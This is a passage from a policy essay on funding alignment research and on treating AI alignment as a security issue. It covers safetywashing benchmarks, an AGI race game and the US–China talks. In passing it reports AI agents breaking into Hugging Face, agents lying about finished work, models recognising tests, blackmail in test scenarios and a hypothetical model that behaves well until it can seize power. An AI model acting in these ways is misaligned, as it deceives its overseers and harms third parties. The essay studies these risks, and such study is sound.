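The two papers are more compatible than you would expect from their titles. Automated researchers are good at improving a score that somebody has already defined, so a donor now has little reason to pay a person $150 an hour to try variations on a known training method for a known problem.

People are still needed to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. It would also be slow on failures that appear only after days of independent work, because it couldn't run hundreds of experiments on them. The researchers see the human role as choosing or building the tests and refining the methods the AI finds.

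Checking automated research may be worth even more. To use invented figures, suppose AI systems eventually do 100 times as much alignment research as people, with a 50% chance that the results are sound. A better way of checking the results that raises this chance to 60% would be worth ten times all the research people could have done directly. These methods must also exist before companies start relying on automated research, which is a reason to fund people now rather than wait for cheaper AI labour.

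This work is hard to fund because it requires experienced researchers, who are already scarce. A newcomer can run a standard test, but only someone who knows the subject well can judge whether a hundred papers share a hidden flaw.

### Did alignment research speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of alignment work that may have backfired. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to produce answers the second one rates highly. Researchers who worried about AI risk helped develop the method. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and drew a lot of money into AI.

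Paul Christiano worked on training AI with human judgements at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and still defends that decision. He thinks researchers have to solve the simple version of a problem before they can make progress on the hard one. Before 2017, most of the researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Debate and similar proposals for supervising stronger systems also depend on learning from such judgements, so somebody had to show that it could work.

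Christiano also thinks the harm was small, because companies would have developed the method anyway and training on good examples of conversation would have worked nearly as well. He guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks slowing AI down at that stage would have had limited value, because most useful safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to dangerous.

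One critic replied that human feedback was the main reason ChatGPT was a better product than its predecessor, and that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat window. But he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2% to 5%, and estimated that its release had moved AI progress forward by one to four weeks.

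These are guesses, and Christiano is judging his own work, but they can give an idea of how much safety work is at stake. If a year is worth about 1,060 researcher-years of safety work, as in the earlier example of a three-year deadline, losing one to four weeks loses roughly 20 to 80 researcher-years. Learning from human feedback could easily make up for that if later alignment methods build on it, but a small improvement to a chatbot's manners, which customers would have demanded anyway, probably wouldn't.

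Another critic argued that the defence contradicts itself, because if companies would have developed the method anyway, the early work can't have done much good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently still matters, which is true, but of the harm as well as the benefit. He doesn't claim that all research on human feedback is worthwhile, and wants researchers to show which important failure each project would help to fix.

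### Safetywashing

Some research may raise safety scores without improving safety. The Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 statement on extinction, led a study of this problem, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The study combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

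| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
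| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text adventures | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Capability tests correlate with one another at about 67.5% on average, so the first four tests in the table are hard to tell apart from them. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

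A property can matter even when the correlation is high. People benefit when a model stops repeating misconceptions, whatever the cause. But if larger models improve on a test anyway, a donor has little reason to pay for that improvement. The tests at the bottom of the table are more interesting to a donor, because progress in AI made those problems worse. Still, a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a meaningless test could have one too.

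Newer evidence shows that such correlations depend heavily on how researchers calculate the score and which models they include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The models' overall accuracy correlated at 0.71 with their general knowledge, but their ability to recognise harmless records correlated at only 0.16. Among the first nine models tested, that second correlation had been 0.85. By R-Judge's main score, a program that calls every record unsafe would beat five of 21 models.

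Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge did somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. They ran each model only once and call their analysis exploratory. Still, this result and those for sycophancy and power-seeking suggest that some of the behaviour that matters most for a takeover won't improve just because models become more capable.

The safetywashing criticism applies less to the experiments on covert actions and automated research. Both compared the same model before and after training, so the improvement can't have come from using a larger model, though it could have come from the model learning to recognise tests.

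### What companies would do anyway

AI companies have good commercial reasons to do much of this work. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, and a business won't trust an agent that leaks its data. Even covert behaviour can hurt sales, because an agent that lies about having finished a job is a poor product. OpenAI took part in the study of covert actions, and Anthropic supported the work on automated researchers and published the software for others to use.

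If a company would have fixed a problem a year later anyway, a donor who pays for the fix now gets one year of better behaviour. That may be worthwhile if superintelligence is close, but the same money could do much more good if spent on a problem that no company would otherwise work on.

Companies have the least reason to fix failures that customers don't notice. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power would sell well until then. A company also has little to gain from proving that its own method will fail on stronger systems, or from a safer method that makes its product much slower than its competitors'. And it may not want to pay for a test that all its rivals could use and that its own model might fail.

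Practical alignment research also can't serve as an independent check on itself. Fortune (2025) reported that outside safety researchers had limited resources and wanted more access to the companies' models. Donors can pay for researchers and computers, but they can't provide access to unreleased models. Outside researchers need the company's consent for that, or a government that can require the company to give them access.

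## What changes when alignment is handled as a security matter?

A government that wants to test an unreleased AI model can ask the company for access, pass an ordinary law requiring it, or claim that national security depends on it. The last option is often the fastest, and it can bring military budgets, secrecy and emergency powers. Alignment benefits only if the government is worried about AI systems escaping human control. So far, governments have mostly worried about people misusing AI and about rival countries getting ahead.

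### How an issue becomes a security matter

The standard theory of securitisation comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who set it out with Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book. They argue that a danger becomes a security issue only after two steps. First, somebody with authority makes a "securitising move" by declaring that the danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state, a culture or the human species. Then an audience, often a parliament or the public, has to accept the claim. If it does, leaders can take exceptional measures that people would normally reject, such as suspending a law or spending money in secret.

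Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, but governments respond with speed limits and seat belts. A terrorist attack that kills fifty people may lead to new detention powers within weeks. Leaders present the two dangers differently, and the public accepts different responses.

In the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, scientists and company heads declared that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Many people agreed, but no government responded with exceptional measures against extinction. By the Copenhagen School's definition, the statement was a securitising move that hasn't succeeded so far.

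Leaders have had more success when they present AI as a matter of national survival. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that China's central government was framing AI as a security matter to win support for its plans from local officials, companies and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology made this easier. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This was an exceptional measure, but restricting access by nationality doesn't make the models any better aligned.

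Buzan and Wæver use the term "macrosecuritisation" for appeals on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity. Nathan Sears studied why these appeals fail and put much of the blame on rivalry between great powers. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries went on to build huge nuclear arsenals. Warning politicians about a threat to everyone may therefore lead each government to seek an advantage for its own country.

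### What a state can add

Like asteroid defence, alignment research protects people who pay nothing for it, so private funders have too little reason to support it. States are used to paying for protection that markets can't provide. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask Congress to give the government's own AI testing centre at least $84 million a year, which is less than 0.01% of US defence spending.

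Security agencies also know how to keep secrets. If a test reveals exactly how to make a model help design a pathogen, it would be reckless to publish the result. The agencies can help companies protect their models from thieves, who could retrain a well-behaved model to do harm. Governments can inspect data centres and sign treaties, and their intelligence services can check whether other countries comply.

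States also have a selfish reason to care about alignment. An army has no use for a weapon that ignores orders, so generals should want reliable systems even if they consider talk of extinction absurd. This is as true in China as in the United States, which gives the two governments something to cooperate on.

The Pentagon seems willing to accept some unreliability. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line from its January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A state gains nothing from a powerful system that it can't direct at all, but it may expect to gain a lot from one that obeys nine times out of ten, especially if it thinks a rival is about to deploy something similar.

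### Secrecy and concentrated power

Secrecy can hide mistakes as well as dangerous information. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators read the transcripts and published an account of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's. If a defence ministry had run the same test, it could have classified the transcripts, and researchers elsewhere would have learned little from the failure. Security bodies don't always withhold such information. Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on its own incident a week after discovering it.

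Treating alignment as a security matter also affects whose intentions a model should follow. In early 2026 Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and mass surveillance within the United States. A model that refuses to help watch millions of citizens is doing what Anthropic intends, but a ministry that wants the surveillance would see the refusal as a fault, and its researchers might have to train it away.

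Members of Congress responded with three bills that would write Anthropic's restrictions into law. In July a Senate committee approved a narrower rule, which bars AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bills illustrate why Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can question both the threat and the response. A minister can more easily avoid those questions after declaring an emergency.

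### Why rivals may race although both expect harm

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a game to explain how fear of a rival can defeat caution. Two countries are close to building AGI. The one that deploys it first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

> leader: (1 − *S*) × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*
>
> follower: *S* × π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D*

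*V* is the value of AGI if it is aligned, and π is the probability that it is. *D* is the damage each country suffers if AGI is misaligned, and *I* is the leader's cost of deploying it. *S* is the follower's share of the prize. Tan mostly sets *S* to zero, assuming that the winner will dominate the loser in every area.

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, because a misaligned AGI would harm both countries no matter who deployed it. When a country compares leading with following, this term cancels out. With *S* at zero, leading is better whenever *V* is more than *I*/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be. But the leader only expects to gain overall if *V* is more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. The two countries therefore race at an expected loss when

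> *I*/π < *V* < (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Here is an example with invented figures, in which the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 8 and the chance of alignment is 80%:

| | Catastrophe costs each country 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each country 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −128 | −328 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −200 | −400 |
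| Advantage of going first | 72 | 72 |
| Prizes for which they race at a loss | 10 to 260 | 10 to 510 |
| Payoff if neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the damage doesn't change the advantage of going first, but it makes the suicide region larger. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't launch first normally survives, so the more terrible a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In Tan's game, waiting gives no protection because the rival deploys anyway.

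The race gets worse if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. The advantage of going first then rises from 72 to 122 in the middle column of the table, and to 172 in the last one. Someone who greatly fears misaligned AI may therefore be especially eager to build AI first. Tan sees this reasoning in how Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have justified their companies.

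The last row of the table shows that each country would be much better off if neither deployed, but Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival won't stop. This is the game's most questionable assumption. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, at RAND, reached a more hopeful result by modelling the choice before a race begins. They found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

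The table shows why. A country that trusts its rival to wait has no reason to give up 0 for −128, but one that expects betrayal prefers −128 to −200. Each country's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it can check what the other is doing. Countries have agreed to limits during a race before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences that both were developing.

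Tan predicts that an accident short of extinction won't slow the race, because it only makes people raise their estimate of *D*. But an accident could also make them lower their estimate of π, the chance of alignment. In the example, racing stops being attractive once π falls below 8%, because the expected prize no longer covers the cost of deployment. So the claim that a state gains nothing from a system it can't direct holds in the game only if the state is almost certain to lose control, and an accident would have to be very convincing to persuade it of that.

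The game also gives a country a reason to share its alignment research. If American researchers find a method that raises China's chance of success from 80% to 95%, the expected American loss from finishing second falls from 200 to 50. Classifying the method to preserve an advantage makes Americans less safe if China wins. This reason for sharing applies only to methods that don't also help China finish sooner.

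To stop the race, Tan suggests requiring each developer to put up a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Smaller deposits would still help, although it is hard to see who could collect one from a superpower. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive at least 45% of it before racing stopped being worthwhile, and a security ministry that thinks in terms of victory and defeat would find that hard to accept. But if AI spreads slowly and several countries benefit anyway, *S* is already well above zero and the pressure to race is weaker than Tan assumes.

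### What governments have done

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Most of those dangers are forms of misuse. Yet the institute continued its alignment work, launching the Alignment Project five months later, and the new name may have made that work easier to defend. The US government also dropped "safety" when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which suggests a focus on national advantage more than on alignment or misuse.

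On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council and, according to the Associated Press, said AI could be a risk to everyone. This was close to a textbook securitising move, because the council can order sanctions and authorise the use of force. The warning was broad enough to include misaligned AI, but a briefing doesn't oblige anyone to act, and the United States and China can each veto any measure that would restrain them.

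Six days later at the White House, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. For example, auditors could help with alignment by checking whether a company monitors its agents during tests, which OpenAI had failed to do. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

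Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that month to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements. The Chinese call the talks the "AI Dialogue". The Americans call them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

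The incident channel could be useful even if the talks achieve nothing else. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might use a similar delay to prepare to retaliate against what looked like a deliberate attack.

By November the plans were somewhat more specific. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said a meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the talks. Such an exchange would be closer to alignment than most of what governments have done in the name of security. But Bessent also expected the rivalry to continue, and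 Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Ordinary legislation deals with loss of control more directly, and legislators can pass it without declaring an emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, point to a Californian law, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which address loss of control and include duties for developers. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether the incidents involved internal use of their own models.

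### What security professionals worry about

If a government made its security agencies responsible for alignment, the results would depend on what the people in them consider dangerous. The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the best evidence on this so far. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which backs a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

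Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% had worked for the US government, typically for around ten years, and some had been generals or senior White House staff. The think tank found them through its own contacts and their recommendations, so people who already took AI seriously are probably over-represented. All respondents were based in the United States, so the survey can't show whether Chinese officials think the same way.

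When asked to name the three greatest threats AI poses to American national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% included people gradually ceding control to AI systems, the option closest to misalignment. An agency staffed by these respondents would probably first fund efforts to stop foreign hackers and bioweapons.

The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was still 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Yet only 26% of respondents put the chance of AI killing over 10 million people by 2050 at 10% or more, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. They may expect people to survive and reverse most losses of control. They may also have understood the phrase loosely enough to include a single agent running on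 a stolen account. Either way, the 33% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give more prominence to another figure, reporting that 61% of respondents rated the risk of a catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people. Nine of them rated the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it.

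In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author says that the recent loss-of-control incidents happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the answers. Several had already happened by then but weren't public yet. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, the day after the survey closed. The respondents might well be more worried about misalignment now.

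They also doubted their own institutions. Many wrote that the government lacks technical staff and has to rely on companies whose claims it can't check. One remarked, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Asked about gaps in the defence against AI threats, 59% named slow response. These answers weaken the case for simply giving alignment to the Pentagon, but they support the request for a better-funded testing centre.

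### A treaty or low-regret measures?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft of the kind of treaty MIRI campaigns for. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

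The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and the treaty would ban anything larger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and send inspectors to monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about five years to reach the banned amount of training, but only 18 days to reach the amount that requires approval. Better algorithms could produce stronger models within these limits,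 so the treaty would also restrict some research. Governments would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. The coalition could sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up valuable technology, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and don't expect the companies to solve alignment in time. They admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

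Fist and colleagues are less certain about the danger. They were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues find good evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They therefore recommend 23 measures they think are worth taking even if the danger turns out to be small, including more transparency from companies, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and joint guidelines with China for managing rapid progress.

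One proposal would slow AI down only under certain conditions. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. If a company crossed that threshold, it would get incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses for existing AI. Overall progress could still be faster than it is today.

| | The treaty | The low-regret measures |
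|---|---|---|
| When AI development slows | As soon as the treaty takes effect | Only if research crosses a danger threshold |
| China's role | Joint leader | Rival, and partner in talks |
| Cost if the danger is small | Decades of lost progress | Low |
| Protection if misaligned superintelligence is close | Strong, if countries comply | Possibly too weak |

The low-regret measures include tighter chip controls to keep China behind. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of their report, that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. With a lead of two years instead of six months, a careful American government could pause for longer. But Tan warns that a country may rush out an unsafe system when it sees its rival about to win. Chinese leaders who believe the United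 States is using talks to secure victory also have less reason to let inspectors in.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and has little faith in alignment research should probably prefer the treaty, provided both governments would keep to it. For someone who puts it at 1%, a halt that may last decades is much harder to justify, and the low-regret measures are a better place to start.

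Both groups should want better ways to check how other countries use their chips. Fist and colleagues propose prizes for new verification methods and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing. The treaty would need the same technology to replace some of its inspectors, and a conditional slowdown would need it in order to be fair to companies and countries that comply. The work is urgent because each improvement in algorithms lets people train a given model with fewer chips. If a few hundred chips eventually become enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors will struggle to find them.
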